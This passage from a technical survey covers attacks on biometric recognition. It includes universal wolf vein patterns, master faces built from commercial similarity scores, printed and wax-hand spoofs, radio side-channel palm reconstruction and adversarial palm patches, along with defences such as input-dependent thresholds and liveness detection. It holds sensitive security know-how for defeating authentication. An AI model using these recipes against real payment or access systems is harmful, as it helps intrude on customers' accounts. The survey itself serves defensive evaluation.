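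WAP can't be lower than FMR, because WAP is the highest match rate of any input and FMR is an average. WAP also sets a minimum on how many inputs an attacker needs to match everyone in a population. If no input matches more than 1% of templates, the attacker needs at least 100. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the matching algorithm but has no sample from the victim.

Une and colleagues illustrated the gap with a simple model of fingerprint matching that has 400 possible positions for minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and four possible directions at each. A template has 40 minutiae, and an input matches if at least 25 of them agree in position and direction. A random input with 40 minutiae matches with a probability of about 2⁻¹¹¹. An input with a minutia at all 400 positions always agrees in position, so only the directions are left to chance, and it matches with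 a probability of about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If ten agreements are enough, this input matches more than half of the time. A system could easily reject a fingerprint with 400 minutiae, but only if its designers had thought to include that check.

### A vein pattern that matches every finger

The best-known wolf is for a finger-vein algorithm that Miura, Nagasaka and Miyatake published in the early 2000s. It works as follows:

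1. Trace dark lines in the infrared image 3,000 times. Mark the pixels that the tracing crosses often as vein and the rest as background.
2. Shrink the image to a third of its width and height, so that each block of 3 × 3 pixels becomes one pixel. A block with seven to nine vein pixels becomes vein, one with up to two becomes background, and one with three to six becomes "ambiguous".
3. Slide the template over the input to find the best alignment.
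4. Compute the mismatch ratio, and accept the finger if it is no higher than the threshold.

The mismatch ratio is

pixels where one pattern has vein and the other background / (vein pixels in the input + vein pixels in the template).

Ambiguous pixels never count as mismatches. This makes sense for honest users, because a block on the edge of a vein can flip between vein and background when the finger moves slightly.

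Watanabe, Shigetomi and colleagues (2006), in *Universal Wolves in a Matching Algorithm for Finger Vein Patterns*, pointed out that an input made entirely of ambiguous pixels can match a template better than the owner's finger does. Suppose the template has 600 vein pixels. A stranger's finger, also with 600, might disagree with it at 480 pixels, for a mismatch ratio of 480/1,200, or 40%. The owner's finger might disagree at 180, for a ratio of 15%. The ambiguous input has no vein pixels and disagrees nowhere, so its ratio is 0/600, or zero.

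A stricter threshold doesn't help, because no ratio is below zero. The input is therefore a universal wolf, which matches every template at any threshold. It is also easy to draw, since vertical lines one pixel wide with gaps of two pixels put exactly three vein pixels in every block. If an attacker could enrol this pattern as a template, every finger would match it.

Watanabe and colleagues suggested rejecting any input that is entirely ambiguous. Because a partly ambiguous input might still match many people, they also proposed comparing its ratio of ambiguous to vein pixels with the template's, and rejecting the input if the ratios differ too much. They left the permitted difference to future experiments. They stressed that the flaw is in the published matching algorithm and may not exist in commercial products. Une and colleagues found no universal wolf for the complete system, which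 includes the line tracing.

In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack* (2016), Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues tested whether the wolf pattern would still work when captured by a real camera. They built a sensor, and made a fake finger from orange rubber plates, adjusting the thickness until it let through about as much infrared light as a human finger. They covered the rubber with a thin white plastic plate to hide its irregularities and a transparent sheet printed with the wolf pattern, which is not a copy of any real person's veins.

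They compared one image of the fake with 280 images of 70 real fingers. At the threshold that gave an equal error rate of 1.6%, the system accepted the fake in 51.6% of comparisons, about 32 times the rate for ordinary impostors. The fake didn't match everyone because noise and uneven light had turned some ambiguous pixels into vein or background. The experiment was small, with one fake and a home-made system. But WAP is a maximum, so a single fake can only give a lower bound, here 51.6%, and a better-made one might be accepted more often.

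### Master veins

An all-ambiguous pattern looks nothing like a finger, and a simple check can catch it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems*, therefore tried two methods of making wolf samples that look like veins.

The first uses an evolutionary algorithm. A generator network turns a short list of numbers into a vein image. The program starts with a set of random lists, compares each resulting image with every image in a dataset, and averages the match scores. The algorithm then proposes new lists near the ones that scored well, and the cycle repeats. This needs only the matcher's scores, so it works on matchers that have no gradients. A GAN used as the generator produced images that didn't look like veins, and a variational autoencoder produced blurry ones. The researchers got clearer images by training the autoencoder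 and then refining its last layers with the GAN's help.

The second method is a version of PGD. A targeted attack normally pushes a network towards one person, but this one aims for equal probability on 5% of the people in the training data and zero on the rest. It blurs each gradient so that the changes form broad marks instead of dots, and it changes only the area that contains veins. Starting PGD from an evolved image can combine the two methods.

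The researchers tested a hand-crafted system and three neural ones. The hand-crafted system, which follows later work by Miura and colleagues, compares patterns by cross-correlation, so the flaw in the mismatch ratio doesn't apply to it. The neural systems use ResNeXt-50, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3 to turn the extracted vein pattern into an embedding. The table gives the share of false matches on 26 people from SDUMLA-HMT whose images the researchers hadn't used to make the attacks.

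| Input | Hand-crafted | ResNeXt-50 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's fingers | 9.0% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| GAN images (not vein-like) | 94.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Evolved master veins | 71.8% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| PGD | 49.5% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Evolution, then PGD | 88.8% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The hand-crafted system accepted almost any image from the GAN, even without evolutionary optimization. But its threshold was lax enough to accept one in eleven ordinary strangers, and the study doesn't report how well the attacks work at a strict threshold.

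The attack mostly failed against the neural systems. The researchers made no progress when they evolved images directly against ResNeXt-50, so the table uses images evolved against the hand-crafted system. Those images still raised ResNeXt-50's false matches from 2.3% to 6.1%. With only 26 people in the test, that could be partly chance, but it is too large a relative increase to ignore.

The attacks worked less well on a second dataset, VERA. The combined attack raised the hand-crafted system's false match rate from 3.1% to 47.7%, but PGD alone barely changed it. The neural systems accepted less than 1% of every kind of master vein, compared with 7% to 8% of ordinary strangers, so an attacker would have had a better chance using his own finger.

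These attacks all insert a clean vein pattern after the system has extracted features from the camera image, and assume that nothing checks for fakes or poor quality. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker could in theory turn a master vein into a camera image or a physical object, but they didn't try it. They also point out that cash machines already use hand-crafted systems, which are expensive to replace.

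### Whether neural matchers have wolves

Neural matchers are not inherently immune to wolves, which are single inputs that match many people. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar found that biometric systems based on machine learning often accept uniformly random inputs at a higher rate than their average false positive rate suggests. But most of the evidence on wolves in neural matchers comes from face recognition.

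A recognition system matches an image to a template if the image's embedding is within a certain angle of it. If many people's templates lie close together, an image whose embedding falls among them will match many of them. In 2021, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported generating "master faces" that each matched about a fifth of the people in a dataset, at a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

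In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested published master faces on six newer networks that the faces weren't made for. At the same nominal FMR, a face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, where a match with any one of a person's images counted. They concluded that master faces do about as well as ordinary impostors unless the attacker builds them for the specific network.

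They also argued that better networks should be even less vulnerable to wolves. If a network separates everyone perfectly, the number of people that fit into the embedding space grows exponentially with its dimension, while the number that one face can match grows much more slowly. However, they could compute this only for 3 to 10 dimensions and had to extrapolate to the 128 or 512 that real systems use. Assuming perfect separation also rules out the crowding that makes wolves possible.

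Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found a way to build master faces for the right network without breaking into anything. Many face systems rely on a commercial service whose name is public, and an attacker can buy access to the same service. The attack has three stages:

1. Submit pairs of public face images and convert the returned scores to cosine similarities. If the columns of a matrix *A* are the hidden embeddings, the similarities form the matrix *S* = *A*ᵀ*A*. Factoring *S* gives *L* = *RA*, the same embeddings turned by an unknown rotation *R*.
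2. Find a few points that together lie close enough to match as many of these embeddings as possible. The rotation doesn't matter, because it preserves all distances.
3. Reconstruct a face image for each point, using more scores from the service.

With 5 to 30 login attempts, the attack succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as ordinary impostors at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The service cost at most $100. The chance of entering any one account is still small. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, 30 ordinary attempts succeed about 0.3% of the time, and the attack raises that to at most about 2.5%. An attacker who tried 10,000 accounts could expect to enter up to 245 of them, compared with 30 using ordinary attempts.

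In *3D Morphable Master Face*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended wolf attacks from flat images to systems that recognise faces in three dimensions. The method of Paik and colleagues needs only similarity scores, so it might also work against a palm recognition service that sells access and returns scores, though palm embeddings may be spread more evenly than face embeddings.

### Thresholds that depend on the input

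A fixed threshold treats every input alike, even one that is suspiciously close to everybody. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, proposed setting a separate threshold for each input. Let *P*ₛ(*x*) be the share of all templates that lie at a distance of less than *x* from input *s*. Choose a limit δ, such as 0.1%, and set

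τₛ = the largest *x* for which *P*ₛ(*x*) < δ.

By construction, no input can match a share δ or more of the templates, so WAP is below δ. The all-ambiguous vein pattern is at distance zero from every template, so its threshold is zero. The rule accepts only distances below the threshold, so it always rejects this pattern.

If the distances from each input follow a normal distribution with mean *m*ₛ and standard deviation σₛ, limiting each input to matching 0.1% of people gives a threshold of τₛ = *m*ₛ − 3.09σₛ. In an invented example, an ordinary input has a mean distance of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so its threshold is 0.357. A wolf has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05. It would match 56% of people with a fixed threshold of 0.357, but only 0.1% with its own threshold of 0.196.

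With this protection, a genuine user whose vein image resembles many others gets a stricter threshold and is rejected more often. In *A new framework for constructing matching algorithms secure against the wolf attack* (2009), Inuma, Otsuka and Imai accept these extra rejections as unavoidable, arguing that a system that admits such an input from its owner would also admit it from an attacker. They later showed in *A Theoretical Framework for Constructing Matching Algorithms Secure against Wolf Attack* (2013) that false rejections can stay low if the scores are normally distributed.

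The method also takes more computation and data, because the guarantee holds only if the system has the exact distribution of distances. Versions that need less of both give up some of the protection. John Daugman's iris matcher, for instance, requires a closer match when eyelids or reflections hide more of the iris. This helps, but the matcher treats all visible parts of the iris as equally informative, and Inuma and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which parts are more informative could still find a wolf.

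Kojima, Shigetomi and colleagues, in *A Matching Algorithm Secure against the Wolf Attack in Biometric Authentication Systems*, suggested a simpler test that also compares the input with the other enrolled templates and rejects it if it matches too many. With 10,000 templates and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an average input matches about one stranger. If matches were independent and equally likely for everyone, rejecting inputs that match more than five strangers would reject about one genuine attempt in 1,700. A wolf that matches 1% of people would match about 100 templates and be rejected. Real people differ in how often they match others, so more genuine attempts would be rejected than this estimate suggests.

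A common objection is that nobody can compute the true WAP of a neural matcher. A few lines of algebra give the exact value for the mismatch ratio, but for a neural network a tester would have to search every possible image. Even choosing the best set of points in the embedding space is NP-hard, so Paik and colleagues used an approximation. Any search gives only a lower limit on WAP, much as an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

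This is more of a problem for certifying a system than for protecting one. Setting an input-dependent threshold requires only the distances from that input to the reference templates, and comparing one embedding with 10,000 others is fast. The estimate is the weak point because, with 10,000 reference templates and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the threshold depends entirely on the closest template. An attacker who knew the reference set could look for an input that is far from those templates but matches many customers.

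An upper limit on WAP is also possible for matchers that use cosine similarity. Take the average of **cc**ᵀ over all templates **c**, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of that matrix. For any input, the average of its squared similarities to the templates is then at most λ. If it matches a share *p* of them at a positive threshold τ, that average is also at least *p*τ², so

*p* ≤ λ/τ².

For templates of 512 numbers spread evenly in all directions, λ is 1/512, and at a threshold of 0.7 no input can match more than 0.4% of them. If the templates are clustered and λ is 0.05, the limit is about 10%. The limit is usually far above the real maximum and applies only to the templates used to calculate it, but an operator could compute it from stored templates without searching for wolves.

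## Fakes and printed patterns shown to the sensor

An attacker at a palm terminal usually has to get past its camera, so changes of a fraction of a brightness level are of little use there. There are three main routes to a wrong acceptance:

- **A copy of a real trait**, such as a printed image of a customer's veins. The attacker needs an image of that customer's hand but can know nothing about the recognition network.
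- **An adversarial pattern on a real hand.** The attacker shows his own palm with a printed patch on it that misleads the network. He needs the network, or a similar one, to design the patch.
- **A digital image injected past the sensor.** The attacker needs a way into the app, the cable or the connection to the server.

Copies and patterned hands are both presentation attacks, because the attacker shows something to the sensor. Sending a digital image that bypasses the sensor is an injection attack.

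### Printed veins

In *On the Vulnerability of Finger Vein Recognition to Spoofing* (2014), Tome, Vanoni and Marcel of Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested whether printed vein images could fool a finger-vein system. They used 100 index fingers from 50 people and an open-source matcher. Using only real fingers, they set the threshold at the equal error rate, which was 4%. At the same threshold, they then compared a print of each finger with its owner's template. The system accepted 86% of the prints, compared with 4% of ordinary impostors.

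Another version of the matcher, which first adjusted the contrast of each image, had the same equal error rate but accepted 76% of the prints.

The researchers had advantages a thief might lack. They printed images from the same kind of sensor they were attacking, and they could watch the sensor's output while they refined the prints. They did not test commercial readers.

A year later, Tome and Marcel did the same for palm veins in *On the Vulnerability of Palm Vein Recognition to Spoofing Attacks*. They tested 90 palms, capturing a print of each one eight times. The table shows four versions of their system, which differ in how the software crops the palm and whether it applies a filter that makes veins clearer.

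| Palm crop | Vein filter | Equal error rate | Prints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the sensor | No | 9.9% | 58.9% |
| Made by the sensor | Yes | 6.3% | 75.1% |
| Made by the recognition software | No | 5.3% | 43.8% |
| Made by the recognition software | Yes | 3.3% | 65.1% |

The filter reduces ordinary errors with both crops, but it also makes the system accept more prints. Tome and Marcel think the filter makes a print's texture look more like a real palm's. The better crop, however, reduces both ordinary errors and accepted prints, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with more accepted fakes.

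Which system is safer therefore depends on how many impostors use prints. With the software's crop and these thresholds, the filtered version lets in fewer impostors if they all show their own hands, but the unfiltered version lets in fewer if more than about one in twelve brings a print. When Tome and Marcel readjusted the thresholds for the expected share of fakes, the unfiltered version had the lower overall error once that share passed roughly one in five.

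The 65.1% figure might be somewhat high. An examiner chose one of each palm's ten real images to print, and two of those ten were also the enrolled images, so the system may sometimes have compared a print with the image it was made from.

*AGVBench* uses the real images from the full dataset behind this study as an accuracy benchmark, VERA220, but none of the prints.

### A wax hand and stolen veins

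In December 2018, Jan Krissler and Julian Albrecht used a wax hand with a printed vein pattern inside to fool commercial vein readers at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig. Krissler said their dummies worked on the latest systems of both major vendors, Fujitsu and Hitachi (Dormehl, 2018, *No vein, no gain*). The two firms had about 95% of the market (Tyson, 2018, *Palm vein security bypassed using wax hand models*). The speakers' slides (Julian and starbug, *Venenerkennung hacken*) list computers, hospitals, cash machines and the headquarters of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, among the places that use vein readers.

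The demonstration proved that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would work. The pair took about 2,500 photographs over 30 days to get a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof biometric palm vein recognition system with inexpensive fake*. Tyson reports that Fujitsu doubted the attack was practical outside a laboratory. The doubt was reasonable for the first attempt, but much of the work went into finding a method, and later attackers would not have to repeat that work.

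The attack also weakened the argument that veins are safe because nobody can see them. Krissler said a modified camera could photograph hand veins from about five metres away.

A thief may not need a camera to copy someone's palm. In *EMPalm*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed palmprint and palm-vein images from the weak radio signals that a scanner's circuits give off while scanning a hand. They tested seven prototype scanners and three commercial ones. The reconstructed images fooled four recognition models 65.3% of the time on average, in tests where the model had to pick the right person out of 100. This rate is for the recognition models alone, so a terminal that also checks for fakes might do better. Still, the attack leaves no trace on the scanner, and customers can't change their veins if the images are stolen.

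Palmprints are easier to photograph than veins because they are on the surface of the skin. Gao and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang presented stolen palmprint images to recognition systems, using photos and monitors. The attacks had high success rates against both older texture-based methods and neural networks.

### The same fakes, different matchers

Idiap's finger-vein study used one type of matcher. In *Extensive Threat Analysis of Vein Attack Databases and Attack Detection by Fusion*, Schuiki, Linortner and colleagues (2022) tested 14 on several sets of fakes, again with the threshold at the equal error rate for real fingers. The table gives results for five matchers on the complete version of VERA, Idiap's finger-vein dataset, and on SCUT-SFVD, from South China University of Technology.

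| Matcher | What it compares | VERA: equal error rate | VERA: fakes accepted | SCUT: equal error rate | SCUT: fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Curvature | Vein lines | 2.7% | 93.2% | 4.0% | 86.3% |
| VeriFinger | Points where veins end or branch | 4.0% | 21.7% | 1.4% | 32.9% |
| SIFT | Small distinctive regions | 4.5% | 14.2% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| Neural network | Learned texture | 6.4% | 17.3% | 0.7% | 68.7% |
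| SURF | Small distinctive regions | 11.4% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 4.2% |

On VERA, Maximum Curvature has the lowest equal error rate of the 14 matchers but accepts nearly all the fakes. SURF's equal error rate with real fingers is four times as high, but it accepts almost no fakes. On SCUT, the neural network is the most accurate matcher but accepts more than two-thirds of the fakes, compared with about a sixth on VERA.

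This is probably because Maximum Curvature reduces an image to its vein lines, which a good print preserves. SIFT and SURF compare finer details that printing alters.

A matcher can be accurate and still reject fakes. On a third dataset, from the University of Salzburg, SIFT had an equal error rate of 1.1% and accepted none of one set of fakes. Maximum Curvature had an equal error rate of 0.6% and accepted 90% of them. But those fakes contained only extracted vein lines, so they were easy to reject for a matcher like SIFT that uses other details.

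The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of matcher. Schuiki and colleagues also tested vein images from the backs of 26 hands. Maximum Curvature separated genuine users from ordinary impostors perfectly, so a range of thresholds gave an equal error rate of zero. The lowest threshold in that range accepted 93% of one kind of fake shown on a phone screen, and the highest accepted none. Tests on ordinary images give no reason to prefer either threshold. The range was unusually wide because all the images of each hand came from one short video, but an operator of any system could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

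### A patch that changes who you are

An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern that an attacker places in view of the camera. It can change pixels by any amount but covers only part of the image, unlike the perturbations in earlier sections. *CAAP*, published in April 2026, describes a cross-shaped patch for palmprint recognition that covers about 4% of the cropped palm. The attacker uses full access to a model to optimise one patch, then reuses it on different hands. The optimisation simulates variations in position, lighting and camera noise so that the patch still works when photographed.

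The researchers attacked four general image networks and three palmprint networks (CompNet, CCNet and CO3Net) on three datasets. All seven had nearly perfect accuracy on clean images. On average, the patch caused a wrong identification on 98.48% of images from Tongji, 91.60% from IITD (Indian Institute of Technology Delhi) and 92.91% from AISEC, the researchers' own collection. These rates count only images that the networks had first classified correctly.

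An impostor would want a targeted attack. The table shows the success of both kinds of attack on IITD.

| Network | Any wrong identity | The chosen identity |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.45% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.71% | 17.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.46% | 25.11% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 98.74% | 16.53% |
| CompNet | 92.98% | 99.65% |
| CCNet | 79.48% | 86.38% |
| CO3Net | 87.39% | 99.44% |

An attacker can easily make the general networks misclassify an image, but it is hard to control which wrong answer they give. With the palmprint networks, the attacker can easily choose the wrong answer, which is worse for a payment system. A targeted patch is a single pattern that makes many different people match the same person, almost the reverse of a wolf sample, which is one sample that matches many enrolled people.

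The last three rows also show that the untargeted attack could have been stronger. A successful targeted attack makes the network give a wrong answer, so it also counts as an untargeted success. The targeted patch fooled CompNet on 99.65% of images, so the untargeted rate of 92.98% understates how often a patch can make CompNet fail.

All the targeted tests used the same target identity, so another target might be easier or harder to imitate.

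#### Unseen models and defences

The patch also worked on networks that the attacker hadn't used. The researchers optimised it on six of the networks and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each network. Its success rate ranged from 79% of images on CCNet to 99% on CompNet. Patches made on Tongji and tested on IITD were less consistent, with success rates from 28% on CCNet to 99% on VGG-16.

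On IITD, the new patch fooled CCNet on 79% of images, while none of six earlier kinds fooled it on more than 10%. CCNet would have seemed fairly safe if tested only against the earlier patches. As with PGD, testing a network against a few known patches gives only an upper limit on its robustness.

Adversarial training only partly protected the three palmprint networks against an adaptive attack, in which the researchers re-optimised the patch against each defended network before testing it.

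#### From the screen to a real palm

Most of these results come from digital images with the patch added by software. In these tests, a small network adjusts the patch's position, angle, size and brightness to suit each palm. Without this adjustment, the success rate against the three palmprint networks fell from over 99% to between 36% and 62%, so the digital results may considerably overstate how well a printed patch, which stays the same for every palm, would work.

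The researchers did try printed patches on ten people, taking 20 photographs of each person for the untargeted attack and 20 for the targeted one. They report high success for untargeted attacks and lower, but still appreciable, success for targeted ones. However, they counted an attack on a person as successful if at least one of the 20 photographs fooled the network. If each photograph has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of success by this measure is

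1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

A patch that worked on only 5% of photographs would score 64%. If the network misidentified 1% of ordinary photographs, the untargeted attack would score 18% with no patch at all. The measure makes some sense for a thief who can try 20 times, but his chance would be much smaller at a terminal that locks after three failures.

The photographs also copied the conditions of the AISEC dataset, in which people laid a hand flat on a desk under a phone. None of the tests included liveness detection, which checks that the hand at the sensor is living. A guard or a simple image check might notice a printed cross in the middle of a palm, but a check for a pulse or skin texture elsewhere on the palm could miss the attack because the hand around the patch is real.

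### How systems detect fakes

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is any method for detecting fakes shown to the sensor. Some detectors check for traces of printing or a screen, such as unusual texture, reflections or flicker. Others check for signs of life. *A Finger Vein Liveness Detection System Based on Multi-Scale Spatial-Temporal Map* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses blood flow, which makes veins expand and contract slightly and changes how much infrared light they absorb. The system records a finger for 1.5 seconds at 120 frames per second, measures the brightness of small blocks along the veins and gives the pattern of changes to a neural network. A fake without moving fluid should show no such pattern.

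The detector was 99.63% accurate on a dataset of real and fake fingers that the researchers made. That figure has the same weakness as clean accuracy, because it covers only the fakes in the dataset. Krissler said in 2018 that measuring blood flow would have caught his wax hand, but he also expected attackers to find ways around it.

Testers use separate error rates for fakes and real hands:

- The **attack presentation classification error rate (APCER)** is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as real.
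- The **bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER)** is the share of real presentations that it classifies as fake.
- The **impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR)** is the share of fakes that the matcher accepts as the person they imitate. The percentages of accepted vein fakes above are of this kind.
- The **impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR)** is the share of fakes that get through the whole system, including both the detector and the matcher.

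If an operator added a detector that misses 10% of attacks (APCER) and rejects 3% of genuine attempts (BPCER) to Idiap's most accurate palm system, which accepts 65.1% of prints, about 6.5% of prints (0.10 × 0.651) would get past both if their errors are independent. In practice, good prints probably tend to get past both, so the share could be as high as 10%. The system would also reject about 6% of genuine attempts instead of 3.3%.

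Because fakes are rare, most alarms will be false. If 100 of a million presentations are fake, this detector catches 90 and flags about 30,000 real hands. A shop could ask flagged customers for a card instead, but it couldn't treat every alarm as an attempted theft.

Another way to detect fakes is to compare the results of several matchers, since a print that fools Maximum Curvature often fails with SIFT. Schuiki and colleagues found a combination of nine matchers that reduced the equal error rate for telling real fingers from fakes to 1.1% on VERA. But they picked it from 16,383 sets of matchers and 42 ways of combining each set's scores. The best of nearly 700,000 combinations will look better than it really is, so it needs testing on new data.

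### New lighting and new cameras

A detector may also fail in conditions missing from its training data. *GBU-Palm* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21,326 videos of 210 palms in six kinds of lighting. The videos show real hands, prints and palms replayed on screens. In one test, all six kinds of lighting appeared in both training and testing, but with different people. In the other, the detector was trained on four kinds and tested on the remaining two. The table shows the results for two video networks, with thresholds set on separate validation data.

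| Network and lighting | Fakes accepted | Real palms rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MViT, familiar | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| MViT, new | 26.3% | 7.7% |
| R(2+1)D, familiar | 9.8% | About 7% |
| R(2+1)D, new | 18.2% | About 8% |

In new lighting, MViT accepted more than three times as many fakes but rejected slightly fewer real palms, so customer complaints would not alert the operator to the problem. It accepted 36.1% of screen replays and 11.5% of paper prints in that lighting.

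Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data rather than the lighting. The first test had 12,152 training videos, while the second had only 4,827, with less than a quarter as many prints. Training on an equally small set with all six kinds of lighting would separate the two effects.

Adding infrared images helped some networks but not others. In new lighting, on videos with both colour and infrared, adding infrared reduced R(2+1)D's average of the two error rates from 8.0% to 4.1%. In familiar lighting, it raised the average for another network, Swin-T, from 19.7% to 23.0%. So an infrared camera doesn't automatically make a vein terminal good at detecting fakes.

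### Fingerprint detectors under attack

LivDet 2025, the most recent competition on fingerprint fakes, tested whole recognition systems as well as fake detectors, and added a test with adversarial perturbations. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three systems that use ordinary contact scanners. The organisers supplied no training images, so the teams had to prepare for fakes they hadn't seen.

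The table gives the results without adversarial perturbations. The last two columns describe the complete systems.

| System | APCER | BPCER | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted (IAPAR) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |
| Derm_C | 96.2% | 1.0% | 18.8% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| jiiov | 27.3% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 16.5% | 89.5% |

UNIFESP let in almost no fakes, but it also rejected almost every genuine user. It still had a higher overall accuracy than Derm_C. For every genuine comparison, the test included two with ordinary impostors and two with fakes, so a system that rejected everyone would have scored 80%.

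In the adversarial test, the organisers altered images of fake fingers to make detectors classify them as real. They used a transfer attack, running an adaptive form of PGD on their own network, which they had trained on older fingerprint images. The fakes fell into seven groups, made from different materials or in different ways.

The detectors reacted very differently:

- **jiiov** accepted more fakes in four of the seven groups. In the worst case, its APCER rose from 30.6% to 78.1%.
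- **Derm_C** often failed to extract any features from the altered images, up to 88% of the time in one group. The system then rejects the image, so its APCER fell to nearly zero.
- **UNIFESP** accepted fewer fakes than before in most groups, with an APCER of at most 6.1% after the attack.

These rates cover only the images that the organisers had attacked successfully, 493 of 670 in jiiov's worst group. Over all the fakes in that group, the increase would probably be smaller. UNIFESP's results don't prove that it is robust, because an attack on its own network could work much better. Orrù and colleagues describe their attack as relatively naive and expect stronger ones to do more damage.

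The competition also tested a detector for fingerprints photographed with a phone. It was at least 95% accurate on three phone models that were also in its training data. On a fourth model that wasn't, its accuracy was 56%, and it rejected 93% of real fingers. MViT made the opposite mistake in new lighting, accepting fakes, so an unfamiliar setting can make a detector either too strict or too lenient.

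### Images that never pass through the sensor

The adversarial attack in LivDet would require injection, as would nearly all the FGSM and PGD attacks on palms and veins in earlier sections. Tome and Marcel note that such indirect attacks require some knowledge of how the system works and usually physical access to parts of it.

An attacker who can send digital images directly to the recognition system may not need an adversarial perturbation. If he has a clean image of a customer's palm, he can send that. A detector that checks for fakes by looking for paper texture or screen flicker will find neither, because the image shows a real hand. If the detector also checks for a pulse, he can send a video of the customer's hand. Perturbations become useful when he has no good image of the customer and has to make another hand match.

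Better image analysis is therefore a poor defense against injection. The system needs evidence that the image has just come from its own sensor. For example, the server can send a new random number for each attempt, and the sensor can cryptographically sign the number and image together. The server can then reject images that are old, altered or from another source.

This is easier for a sealed terminal than for a service like Tencent's Palm X, which uses the customer's own phone or computer camera. An attacker can own that device, change its software and try as often as the server allows.

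## The argument against accuracy-only evaluation, premise by premise

The attacks in the previous sections support one argument about systems that guard something:

1. A security system faces people who choose what to show it.
2. Clean metrics, such as clean accuracy, the equal error rate and the ordinary false match rate, average over inputs that nobody chose.
3. Performance on chosen inputs can be far worse than on ordinary ones, and can rank systems in a different order.
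4. Some of the attacks that cause this are within a real attacker's reach.

So clean metrics can't certify that a system is secure.

Accuracy still matters even if this conclusion is right. Anyone can present their own hand while claiming to be someone else, so a system that accepts many such impostors is insecure. Poor clean metrics are therefore enough to reject a system, though good ones don't establish that it is secure.

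### An earlier version

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017, first published in a journal in 2014) made much the same argument about spam filters, intrusion detectors and biometric systems in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. Ordinary testing assumes that the data a system receives in use will resemble the data its designers collected. An attacker breaks that assumption by adapting to the system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore ask designers to specify an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, simulate the attack before release, and measure the system's performance under it.

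They treat the data under attack as a mixture of altered and unaltered samples. For a biometric system this gives

overall false acceptance rate = (1 − *q*) · FMR + *q* · *A*,

where *q* is the share of impostor attempts that use the attack and *A* is the share of those attempts that succeed.

Their biometric example combines face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors. They then simulated a perfect fake of one trait by replacing each impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's score. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a fake face and about 70% of those with a fake fingerprint. If only one impostor in 100 had a fake fingerprint, the overall false acceptance rate would be about 0.8%, eight times the ordinary rate.

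Biggio and colleagues admit that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic. But the 70% figure isn't absurd, because Idiap's most accurate palm-vein system accepted 65.1% of actual printed fakes.

### How common attackers need to be

Few people would dispute that payment terminals and locked doors attract people who want to fool them. It is harder to say how many such people there are, and their number affects how much accuracy an operator should give up for robustness.

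*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison in which a defended image classifier is less accurate than an undefended one on clean images but more accurate under attack. The defence is worth having only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs, or about one in 14, and hardly any shop would expect that share of its customers to be attackers.

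That figure treats all errors as equally harmful. Let *c* be the clean accuracy lost, *r* the accuracy gained under attack, and *k* the harm of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error. The defence breaks even when

(1 − *q*) · *c* = *q* · *r* · *k*.

With *k* = 1, a break-even point of 7.1% means *c*/*r* is about 0.076. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the break-even point falls to about one input in 1,300. Even rare attacks can therefore justify a real loss of accuracy.

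### What ordinary inputs leave out

The claim that clean metrics leave out deliberate attacks is true almost by definition, and the bodies that set accuracy requirements agree. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, state that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, likewise warn that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

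One could reply that a large enough test would eventually include the dangerous inputs. Gilmer and colleagues disagree among themselves about a related point. According to their main text, a classifier with errors on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack, so a defence that raises ordinary error probably makes a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, objects that the share matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat the errors. FGSM, for example, produces only a vanishingly small share of possible images, but most undefended networks fail on them.

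Goodfellow's view fits biometrics better. No sample of real fingers would contain the striped pattern that matched every finger-vein template, but an attacker who has read the matching algorithm can draw it.

### Whether rankings really change

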